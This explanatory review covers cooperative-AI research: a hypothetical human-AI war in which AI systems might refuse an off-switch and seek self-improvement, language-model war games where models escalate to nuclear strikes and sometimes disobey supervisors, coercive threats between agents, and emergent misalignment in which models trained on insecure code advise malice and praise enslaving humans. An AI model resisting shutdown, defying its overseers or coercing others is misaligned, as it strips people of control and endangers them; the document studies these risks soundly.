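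Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of victory, and there has never been such a war. People may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 1. If the AI systems put theirs at 0.3, the two sides' expected winnings add up to 1.3 times whatever the war leaves intact. A deal is then possible only if war would destroy at least about 23 per cent of the prize.

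AI systems may also grow stronger quickly, which creates the commitment problem that Powell described. Some of the most obvious compromises would make this problem worse. People might ask AI systems to accept an off-switch, while the systems might ask for freedom to improve themselves. Either concession changes who would win a later war, so the side that makes it has to expect worse terms afterward.

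A war might be hard to limit once it began. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too. Human armies can use borders, cities and the difference between soldiers and civilians to form such expectations. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

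People could also start the war for selfish reasons. Goldstein notes that some scholars see the Falklands war of 1982 as a diversion from Argentina's domestic problems, and worries that leaders might similarly attack AI systems after blaming them for lost jobs. The leaders who ordered such an attack would endorse it, like the leader who wanted the territory war for its popularity.

Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, trade between people and AI systems, and a physical territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. Goldstein also suggests making AI systems very different from one another so that they find it harder to act together. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, but it would work against this last measure by also giving the AI systems a place to organise.

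## What experiments with AI models show

Researchers can test only parts of each rationale, because they can't run controlled experiments on wars between governments or on AI systems far more capable than any that exist. If AI is going to make human conflict worse by influencing leaders' decisions, researchers should find that AI models sometimes favour escalation where people would hold back, and that people sometimes follow their advice. If AI systems are going to fight each other, researchers should find that systems that learned separately sometimes fail to reach deals that both would prefer.

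### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues designed a war game for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In each game, one model played eight fictional nations, with goals and histories loosely based on real ones, over 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. Five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, each played ten games from each of three starting points: a calm world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

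Rivera and colleagues scored every action, from −2 for a peaceful step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. No model's score fell significantly over the 14 days. In the calm world, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. All the models built up their armed forces, even though disarming improved a nation's political stability.

Nuclear strikes were rare in most of the games. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the calm world. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes, and its stated reason for one was "We have it! Let's use it."

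The escalation score can mislead because it adds up actions, so a model that takes many actions can look dangerous. In the calm world, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without taking any violent actions. Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44, although 2.6 per cent of its actions were violent and another 0.2 per cent were nuclear.

These games support the claim that delegating foreign policy to the models of 2023 would have been dangerous, and they suggest that safety training made a large difference. They do not show whether a government would delegate such decisions, or whether people in the same position would have done better.

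A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In the study, better reasoning did not reduce the danger, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Disobeying those orders is a failure of intent alignment, so it is a reason to fear AI in command of weapons but only a weak reason for research on cooperation.

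A simple instruction may substantially reduce escalation by AI models. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm-world game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its choices less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of such models in national security are premature.

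Results from one small model can't support so broad a conclusion, and the game did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. If restraint puts a state at a disadvantage, a government that fears its rival may leave the 50 words out. Even a simple technical fix could then depend on an agreement between governments, which is the kind of problem the human-conflict rationale is about.

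### Frontier models in nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis. They moved at the same time, each announcing what it intended to do and then choosing an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. Payne ran 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

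The models used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for limited use against military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved conceding something. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

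In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost to every rival and rarely used nuclear weapons. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, a government that tested an AI adviser only in calm conditions could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis. This strengthens the worry about delegating fast decisions to AI, but a government could still refuse to delegate them.

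Models appear less aggressive when they advise on one decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varied the country each model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, and nuclear threats and use together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of a model's answers.

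Part of the gap between the two studies comes from repetition. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, at least one strike would occur in 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent, of games. A recommendation that is rare in a single answer could therefore become likely over a long crisis. Repetition doesn't explain all of the 95 per cent, though, and the rest is probably due to the different models and the pressure of an ongoing contest.

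Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether a state should join agreements to limit nuclear weapons, which is closer to the concerns of cooperative AI. Training a model to avoid violence evidently doesn't make it willing to enter agreements. Gemini was the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis, but it recommended against cooperating on arms control 69 per cent of the time. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it recommended against arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

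The refusals may have been more cooperative than they look. In a small follow-up, the models could reject the listed options and suggest something else. They did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Such an agreement needs a way to check that the other side has met them, so this result fits the case for research on verification better than the case for making models more generous.

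All these results depend heavily on the set-up. When Jensen and colleagues gave a model each crisis prompt five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the prompts. On 24 per cent, it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Payne's games always ended with a winner, which gave the models little reason to look for a compromise. Some of the scenarios also warned a model that its opportunity might not come again, which helps explain why the models argued for acting at once. The percentages are evidence that a behaviour is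 possible and that a few words can make it much more or less common, but they are not forecasts of what a government's AI would do.

### Comparisons with people

None of the games so far shows whether AI would make leaders' decisions worse, because people also escalate crises. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models in the same game. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised a US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams, including their discussions.

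The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were less violent than the experts in at least one way, as they were more likely to order the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let a new AI weapon pick out targets.

Instructions sometimes had unexpected effects. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's three priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. A human adviser might also fire sooner to protect a crew, but a leader who asked to avoid escalation would expect that request to influence the decision.

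The models' simulated discussions may be more worrying than their choices. Lamparth and colleagues found the discussions shallow, with a "farcical harmony" among the players. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. In 1962 the Soviet submarine didn't fire because one officer disagreed with two others. If a government replaced a group of advisers with a model that only imitated a group, it could lose that kind of disagreement without noticing.

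The experiment supports the premise that outcomes can change when models replace people. It doesn't show that outcomes usually get worse, and all three models are now old. It also didn't test the more likely arrangement, in which a person receives a model's advice and then decides.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied that arrangement with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then heard a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

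Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

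Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, failing to take correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This can be just as deadly. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

This result is mildly reassuring about the risk that bad AI advice will make human conflict worse, because the cadets didn't simply obey the machine and paid attention to how well tested it was said to be. But it also weakens the hope that good AI advice will prevent wars, since people may ignore it. Training might explain why the cadets did better than the public, though the two groups also differed in other ways, and the public had answered three years earlier.

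Identifying an aircraft is very different from deciding whether to go to war. Kahn and colleagues measured these mistakes only in the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide. A president who hears that a rival is about to attack has no such guide, and officers may not have time to use one. Kahn and colleagues describe a US Army unit in which 20 people with an AI targeting system matched the work of an earlier cell with more than 2,000 support staff, so each of the 20 presumably has far more recommendations to check.

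### Agents that learn separately

The experiments on conflict between AI systems began with much simpler agents. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, wanted to know whether agents that had learned to cooperate could still do so with a stranger. Their main example was a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

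| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to end up at the same concert, but there are several reasonable ways to choose which one. Bach gives the larger total payoff, 5 compared with 4. Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 rather than 1. Tossing a coin gives A 3 and B 1.5 on average. These payoffs have the highest product, so the Nash bargaining solution is to toss a coin.

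The prisoner's dilemma has only one obvious way to cooperate, so agents that learn not to cheat will usually recognise cooperation by an unfamiliar agent.

Stastny and colleagues let pairs of agents learn by trial and error over many rounds. They then tested each agent with its training partner (self-play) and with partners from other training runs (cross-play). The Center on Long-Term Risk sees cross-play as an imitation of encounters between AI systems from different developers.

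In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, the agents generally kept cooperating when paired with agents they had not trained with. In Bach or Stravinsky and a harder coin game, they did slightly worse with new partners that followed the same standard of fairness and much worse with those that followed a different one.

In an invented example, half of all training runs settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky. Partners from the same run always meet at the concert and earn a combined 4.5 on average. Partners from different runs meet only half the time, so their combined average falls to 2.25. An agent's own training would not have revealed the problem, because the agent always did well with its original partner.

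In the harder coin game, some agents wrongly treated a different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it. This is a small version of Kokotajlo's story about two AI systems that each think the other is a bully. Harming each other was not one of the agents' goals, and they had access to each other's payoffs, so private information didn't cause the punishment.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accepted several standards of fairness and could switch when a partner seemed to be following another. These agents cooperated much more often in cross-play. In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents failed to coordinate only when they shared no standard.

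This flexibility lets a stubborn partner get its preferred concert. Suppose A accepts either concert and B accepts only Stravinsky. A gets 2, when it could have had 4 with a partner willing to go to Bach. That is still better than the 0 it would get by refusing Stravinsky, but each agent has reason to be the stubborn one. If both are stubborn, they fail to coordinate, as before.

The experiment is good evidence for one premise of the AI-conflict rationale, that separately trained agents can each be competent and still fail together. It is much weaker evidence about advanced AI. These agents couldn't discuss the problem, while two people in the same position would phone each other. The only harm was also a missed concert, since no agent could threaten anything worse.

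### Threats between language models

Language models can talk to each other, but this doesn't guarantee agreement. In Payne's games, where AI systems played both leaders, opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and other nuclear-level actions. The threats that worked generally came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

Payne's games also suggest how the mistaken certainty that makes Chicken so dangerous could arise. GPT-5.2 held back so consistently in some games that its opponents learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Gemini made similar mistakes in two other games. In one, it noted that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still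 predicted only a threat.

This supports Clifton's point that capable systems can misjudge each other even after a long history of interaction. But Payne's models could not bind themselves to what they announced, so the games test mistaken expectations and do not test the danger of irrevocable commitments.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) examines threats in a more ordinary setting, where one agent pressures another that has to approve or reject something. Attackers made conditional threats in 54 per cent of the exchanges that involved coercion, and punished the target as a demonstration in 65 per cent. Some attacking models never made a conditional threat, while others did so nearly every time. A capable language model is therefore not necessarily ready to threaten others, which gives some support to the Center's view that developers can influence this readiness.

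When the targets refused, they named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said in 77 per cent that it had no bearing on their decision. When they approved, they mentioned the threats or their costs in 71 sentences but never as a reason for approving. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because an agent that had given in might not admit it. An approval between two software agents is also limited evidence of how far either would go in a dispute over something it valued highly.

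*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines how the target of a threat should respond. A surrogate goal can protect an agent only if threats against it work just as well as threats against what the agent values. Otherwise, the threatener has no reason to target the harmless goal. The agent therefore needs to respond consistently to threats before anyone can redirect them to the surrogate goal.

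One prompt in these experiments tells the agent to ignore bluffs and silly threats, such as a protester's vow to stop watering some houseplants, but to give in when a threat is credible and ignoring it would be far worse for the user than meeting the demand. That is sensible in a single encounter, but anyone who knows the rule can gain by making a large enough threat, as with the agents Kokotajlo calls cowards. Adding a surrogate goal would make an executed threat less harmful, but it wouldn't make the agent harder to exploit.

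## Which research each rationale puts first

People who fear that AI will push governments into war should prioritize research that helps governments reach agreements and keep them. If the worry is war between AI systems, it matters more to study how those systems bargain, what they can bind themselves to and whether they want to hurt one another. Some research addresses both risks.

### Research against human conflict

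Forecasting systems can prevent a war caused by a mistaken estimate. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, the two sides fought because A put its chance of winning at 0.6 and B put A's chance at only 0.3. If both had trusted a forecast that put A's chance at 0.4, A would have demanded at least 30 and B at least 50, leaving 20 to bargain over. The true figure could still have been 0.6, because peace required only an estimate that both sides believed. Someone with this aim should therefore prefer a forecasting method that rivals can inspect to a more accurate one that a single government keeps secret.

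An AI mediator could propose a deal that both sides prefer to war and still be turned down. In another version of the dispute, A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30, and it demands 90 despite a 40 per cent risk of war. Both sides would prefer a mediator's proposal of 60 to war, whichever cost B faces. But A would refuse it, because A expects 74 from its ultimatum. An AI mediator is probably most useful where nobody can dictate terms, or where there are so many parties and documents that people overlook a deal they would all accept. The Cooperative AI Foundation has given $213,707 to a Harvard project on the second kind of case. The researchers use language models to extract key facts from the case files of humanitarian negotiations, and machine learning to suggest which coalitions to build. They plan to test the method with working frontline negotiators.

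Verification can slow a race. In the usual view of the AI race, each side gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose the two sides agree not to race, and inspectors detect a secret project with probability p, early enough for the other side to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2p on average, which is less than 3 if p is above 0.5, so inspectors could miss four secret projects in ten and still deter cheating. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 10 − 8p, and inspectors would have to catch more than seven in eight.

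Limits on automated escalation give people time to notice a mistake. In the earlier example of two warning systems, automatic retaliation caused an accidental attack about once every five years. If both armies added a delay, and officers used it to recognise nine out of ten false alarms, an accidental attack would happen about once every 50 years. The technical problem is to design a delay that leaves neither side defenceless, and to let each side confirm that the other hasn't switched its delay off.

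Verification should probably come first on this list because, unlike better forecasts and mediators, it also helps in the earlier power-shift example, where neither side misjudges the other. Armies that agree to slow down their weapons also need a way to check that the other side has done so.

### Research against conflict between AI systems

When two AI systems disagree about the facts of a dispute, they may also disagree about whether a threat is credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed a family of methods called collaborative game specification to prevent this. The systems agree on an explicit model of their situation, including how likely each is to be bluffing, and then use the model to find a settlement. But two systems can accept the same model and still be committed to incompatible demands.

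The Center has therefore also looked at how developers could agree on bargaining standards before their systems meet. In the earlier concert example, agents from different training runs earned a combined 2.25 on average because half insisted on Bach and half on Stravinsky. If their developers had all agreed to decide by coin flip, the same agents would have earned 4.5. Each developer would prefer the standard that favours its own agent, so choosing one is itself a bargaining problem. But it should be easier to solve if the developers choose before they know which side of each dispute their agents will be on.

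Under the AI-conflict rationale, research on commitment has to be more selective, favouring particular kinds of commitment over a general increase in the power to make them. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma can promise to cooperate if and only if the other agent has made the same promise. This promise is useless for extortion, because the only penalty for an agent that declines is the loss of cooperation. But a system that can bind itself in this way may also be able to bind itself to fight unless it gets 60 per cent of a resource.

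Removing spite is a more direct approach. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as a terminal preference (one held for its own sake) for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. An agent without spite might still make threats to win concessions, so work on spite leaves most of the bargaining problem unsolved. However, it could help even with a system that developers had failed to align.

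### Surrogate goals

If AI systems are going to threaten one another anyway, surrogate goals may make the threats harmless. Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed the idea at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes a realistic case in which a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an entry in its business directory. Suppose the owner has an AI agent that cares as much about stopping the company from burning that sum of money as about stopping the rumours. The company can then threaten to burn the money instead. It is as likely as before to get its fee, and if the agent refuses, the company loses the same amount but the restaurant keeps its reputation.

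Suppose both sides stand firm in 10 per cent of such disputes, the company then carries out its threat, and the rumours cost the restaurant 100. The restaurant's expected loss from executed threats is 0.1 × 100 = 10 per dispute. If the company burns money instead of spreading rumours, that loss falls to 0. The company is no worse off, so it has no reason to object.

The result depends on neither side changing how often it threatens or gives in. There are at least three ways this could go wrong.

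The agent might take threats to burn money less seriously because it knows that nobody will be hurt. The company would then go back to threatening rumours, and the restaurant's expected loss would return to 10. The agent could discourage this by giving in slightly less often to threats of real harm, but it would then also treat companies that had never heard of surrogate goals more harshly.

The company might also make more threats, because spreading rumours could bring a lawsuit while burning its own money might not. Suppose the agent originally gives in to 30 per cent of the companies it deals with, losing 20 each time, so that its expected loss is 6 from giving in and 10 from rumours. The surrogate goal removes the 10, but if threats became so common that the agent gave in to 80 per cent of companies, it would lose 16 from giving in, as much as it lost in total before. Carrying out the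 harmless threat therefore has to hurt the company about as much as carrying out the original one, counting lawsuits and lost reputation.

Finally, the restaurant owner might feel protected and tell the agent to bargain harder. Suppose both sides now stand firm in 30 per cent of disputes. If a third of companies ignore the surrogate goal and still threaten to spread rumours, the expected loss is 1/3 × 0.3 × 100 = 10, the same as with no surrogate goal. If more than a third ignore it, the owner is worse off than without one. If the agent had not changed its behaviour, the loss with a third ignoring it would have been 3.3.

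*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni) treats the last problem as a form of moral hazard, like that of an insured driver who takes more risks. One possible safeguard is to require an agent to make the same demands it would make if the other side refused to take part in the scheme. A stricter requirement is that it make the same demands it would have made if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60 per cent from everybody might meet the weaker requirement but fail the stricter one, because it would have demanded only 50 if it had expected real fights. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter requirement is necessary. If it is, developers should give an agent its surrogate goal before anyone decides how hard it will bargain.

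### Trying it with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested whether the target of a threat can meet its half of the condition. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios like the one about the restaurant, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They wanted models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to give in to both equally often.

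Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. One copy of the model checks whether the message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second copy rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and a third copy responds to the rewritten version. The third copy isn't shown that the real threat was harmless, so that fact can't weaken its response. Training a model on examples of the desired responses worked about as well as the three-step method.

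The methods differed more in their side effects. An agent with this surrogate goal shouldn't, for example, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the specially trained models. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points, or more than 10 if the model had to answer without reasoning first.

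In early tests, however, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a promise to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so the prompt described earlier told them to ignore silly threats. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that it produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These results make the target's half of the condition look achievable, at least when the only choices are to give in or refuse. Real targets have more options. A business can answer a hostile advertising campaign with its own advertisements, but the equivalent response to burning money is not obvious. The experiments also didn't include a threatener who had to decide whether to trust the agent, so they can't show that anyone would choose the harmless threat.

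### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalized surrogate goals into a theory of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents interact so that everyone does at least as well as they would have otherwise, whatever the outcome would have been. The parties can therefore agree to it without agreeing about who would have won.

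DiGiovanni and colleagues define the idea for agents that act through programs, which can respond to each other's contents. Let p be the programs the agents would have used and f(p) the programs they use after a change f. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in the set considered, every agent's payoff is at least as high under f(p) as under p. The definition doesn't require p to be fair or sensible.

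Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through an example based on Chicken in which the second player has an added option called Concede. When the first player dares and the second concedes, the payoffs are 8 and 0. The second player never chooses Concede voluntarily, because swerving is always better, but the two players can use it as part of a deal.

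Before playing, they sign a binding agreement to play a "token game". Each writes down "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and the agreement specifies what they will then do in the real game. The payoffs change as follows, with the first player's given first:

| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
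| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "Dare" and the second writes "Swerve", the second concedes in the real game and the first gives the second 3 of the 8, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "Dare", a random device makes them crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes them both swerve. Their average payoff is then 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2.

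Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. In both games, each player is willing to choose at random if the other dares one time in six. A player who expected the other to back down in the original game can still expect that in the token game. The example therefore meets the condition that neither side changes how often it threatens or yields, provided that people or machines play games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't test this assumption on real players.

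The players can't remove the crash entirely, because if writing "Dare" were safe, both would always write it. A safe Pareto improvement has to keep enough of the punishment for standing firm to preserve the original incentives. A surrogate goal does this by giving the agent a reason to avoid something its principal doesn't mind.

Some games have no such improvement, even if the players can pay each other. In a version of Chicken without Concede, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise, so no outcome without a crash can be made better for one player without making it worse for the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld got around this by adding an outsider. The players agree that if both dare, they will avoid the crash but pay the outsider the 24 points they save, so each still ends up with −9. They sell the outsider the right to this payment beforehand and split the price.

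If each player dares one time in six, both dare in one game out of 36. The outsider collects 24 in that game, so the right is worth 2/3. The players' average total is 5⅓ without the sale and 6 with it, which is the most they could have got by cooperating perfectly. The outsider must not be able to influence the game, since it profits when both players dare.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. They found that payments made token games useful much more often. Payments also tended to give the players more to argue about, because there were more ways to divide the gains.

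All of this assumes that players can make binding agreements and transfer value without loss. Two governments usually can't make binding agreements with each other, so the method is of limited use to someone worried about ordinary wars. It might become useful to governments if they gave AI negotiators the ability to make such agreements.

### Getting both sides to agree

AI systems can also try to repair a negotiation after it breaks down. DiGiovanni describes two agents deciding what values to give a successor. A demands a 50 per cent share of those values. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause under which, if their demands clash, both will try to seize control without using any doomsday device. The clause takes effect only if the other agent has added one too. They would still demand 50 and 80 per cent and still fight, but they wouldn't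 destroy everything.

A better clause could have them honour the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

However, B might demand even more once it knows that a clash will be less destructive. DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents still prefer to add such clauses. The idea is that after a clash, neither agent offers the other more than the other would have received by accepting its original demand. In the example, B could have had 50 by accepting A's terms, so it gets at most 50 after a clash. Likewise, A gets at most the 20 it could have had by accepting B's terms. B therefore gains nothing by holding out for a clash.

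Under these conditions, neither side does worse than if it had given in completely. This still wastes 30 of the 100, but it is far better than a doomsday device. It may also keep A and B from fighting over which safe Pareto improvement to use.

The proof assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. It also assumes that each believes a rival who refuses to take part won't bargain harder against those who do, which seems the most doubtful assumption. A rival might reason that anyone who uses such clauses is anxious to avoid a fight, and raise its demands without checking further. DiGiovanni accepts that this could happen, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists looking aggressive as one reason an agent might opt out.

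Oesterheld has also pointed out that showing a new arrangement beats the default doesn't show that an agent should choose it, because some third arrangement might suit that agent better. For example, a company might prefer an AI agent that never gives in to threats over one with a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by looking for changes that improve on any strategy an agent might have chosen, including never giving in to threats.

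DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, so the case for working on these improvements now depends on how likely early systems or their supervisors are to rule them out by mistake. Nobody has a good estimate of that likelihood. But preserving the option takes few resources and the potential loss is very large, so some effort seems justified even if such mistakes are unlikely.

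### The Center's current priorities

At the start of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had not decided what to concentrate on. Its *2025 Plans* listed three candidates for its main experimental work: the personalities that AI models develop, how models behave in long interactions with one another, and the use of AI assistants for strategy research. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* reports that it chose personalities, which it calls personas, and that its theoretical work would focus on safe Pareto improvements. The center published agendas on both in 2026.

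Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed identifying the properties that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict and testing current systems for them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* replaced that programme and aims to find out how such properties arise and how developers can steer them.

The agenda treats a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. A language model learns many of them from human writing, and later training strengthens some at the expense of others. If a developer rewards one trait, the model may also adopt the rest of the bundle. In one experiment that the Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to, researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting models also gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, although nobody had trained them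 to. The Center reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

This matters for spite because developers may not be able to predict every situation in which an AI system could hurt someone. If spite comes as part of a persona, developers might prevent it by avoiding training that brings out that persona. The Center has been studying whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings, but has not published the results.

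It has also helped to develop a possible treatment, inoculation prompting. Suppose training examples teach a model to write in capital letters, which the developer wants, and in Spanish, which the developer doesn't. The developer adds an instruction to every example telling the model to write in Spanish. Because the instruction already calls for Spanish, the model has less to learn from the Spanish in the examples. When the developer later removes the instruction, the model keeps the capital letters but mostly stops using Spanish. The same method reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by training on bad code. Prompts that resemble the original instruction can still bring the unwanted trait back, though a 2026 refinement greatly reduced this.

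There is good evidence that narrow training can change a model's character, but much less that developers could use such training to keep spite out of a highly capable system whose goals they had otherwise failed to control.

The Center's shift to personas also takes it beyond the AI-conflict rationale. Its earlier experimental agenda concentrated on suffering caused by conflict, but the new one also covers motives, such as sadism, that could lead an AI system to cause suffering without any conflict. Much of the new work is close to ordinary alignment research, and the Center says that OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on some of it.

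This was partly intentional, as the 2025 plans called for research that outsiders could easily understand and that would help the Center work with leading AI companies. An organisation's agenda also reflects whom it hopes to influence and which researchers it can hire, so it is an imperfect guide to what its premises imply. Research on safe Pareto improvements follows much more directly from the fear of conflict between AI systems.

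Under the 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center plans to look for cases in which current models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements, study which early decisions could have the same effect, and prepare AI assistants to take over some of the theory. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material. This might be a reason to wait for better assistants, but it also means that people can't rely on today's models to avoid ruling out these improvements.

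The Center is small. For 2026 it sought $400,000 in donations and planned to hire one to three experimental researchers.

### A portfolio with mixed motives

Macroscopic Ventures has given grants to both the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center, and it made about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the *Macroscopic Ventures* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. One of the funder's aims is to reduce existential risks from conflict.

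In *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation gives two examples of the large-scale benefits it is looking for: AI tools that help vast populations make decisions together, and technical research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI systems, which it notes are increasingly used in military situations. The foundation gave highest priority to understanding and measuring the abilities and dispositions that matter for cooperation. This work could serve either rationale, since a government might use a test to find out whether an AI adviser is reckless, and a developer might use the same test to find out whether its agent makes threats.

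Under its guidelines, the foundation supports "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI". Helping people cooperate to build AI doesn't necessarily qualify. An AI tool for inspecting data centres seems to fit, while ordinary diplomacy between rival developers might not, even if it did more to slow an AI race.

Through the end of 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants went mainly to research on how artificial agents cooperate. It gave $500,000 to Conitzer's Carnegie Mellon University laboratory, whose aims include avoiding catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems, and $450,000 to research on how language models negotiate and deceive. None of the twelve grants it listed in December 2024 was specifically for preventing wars between states.

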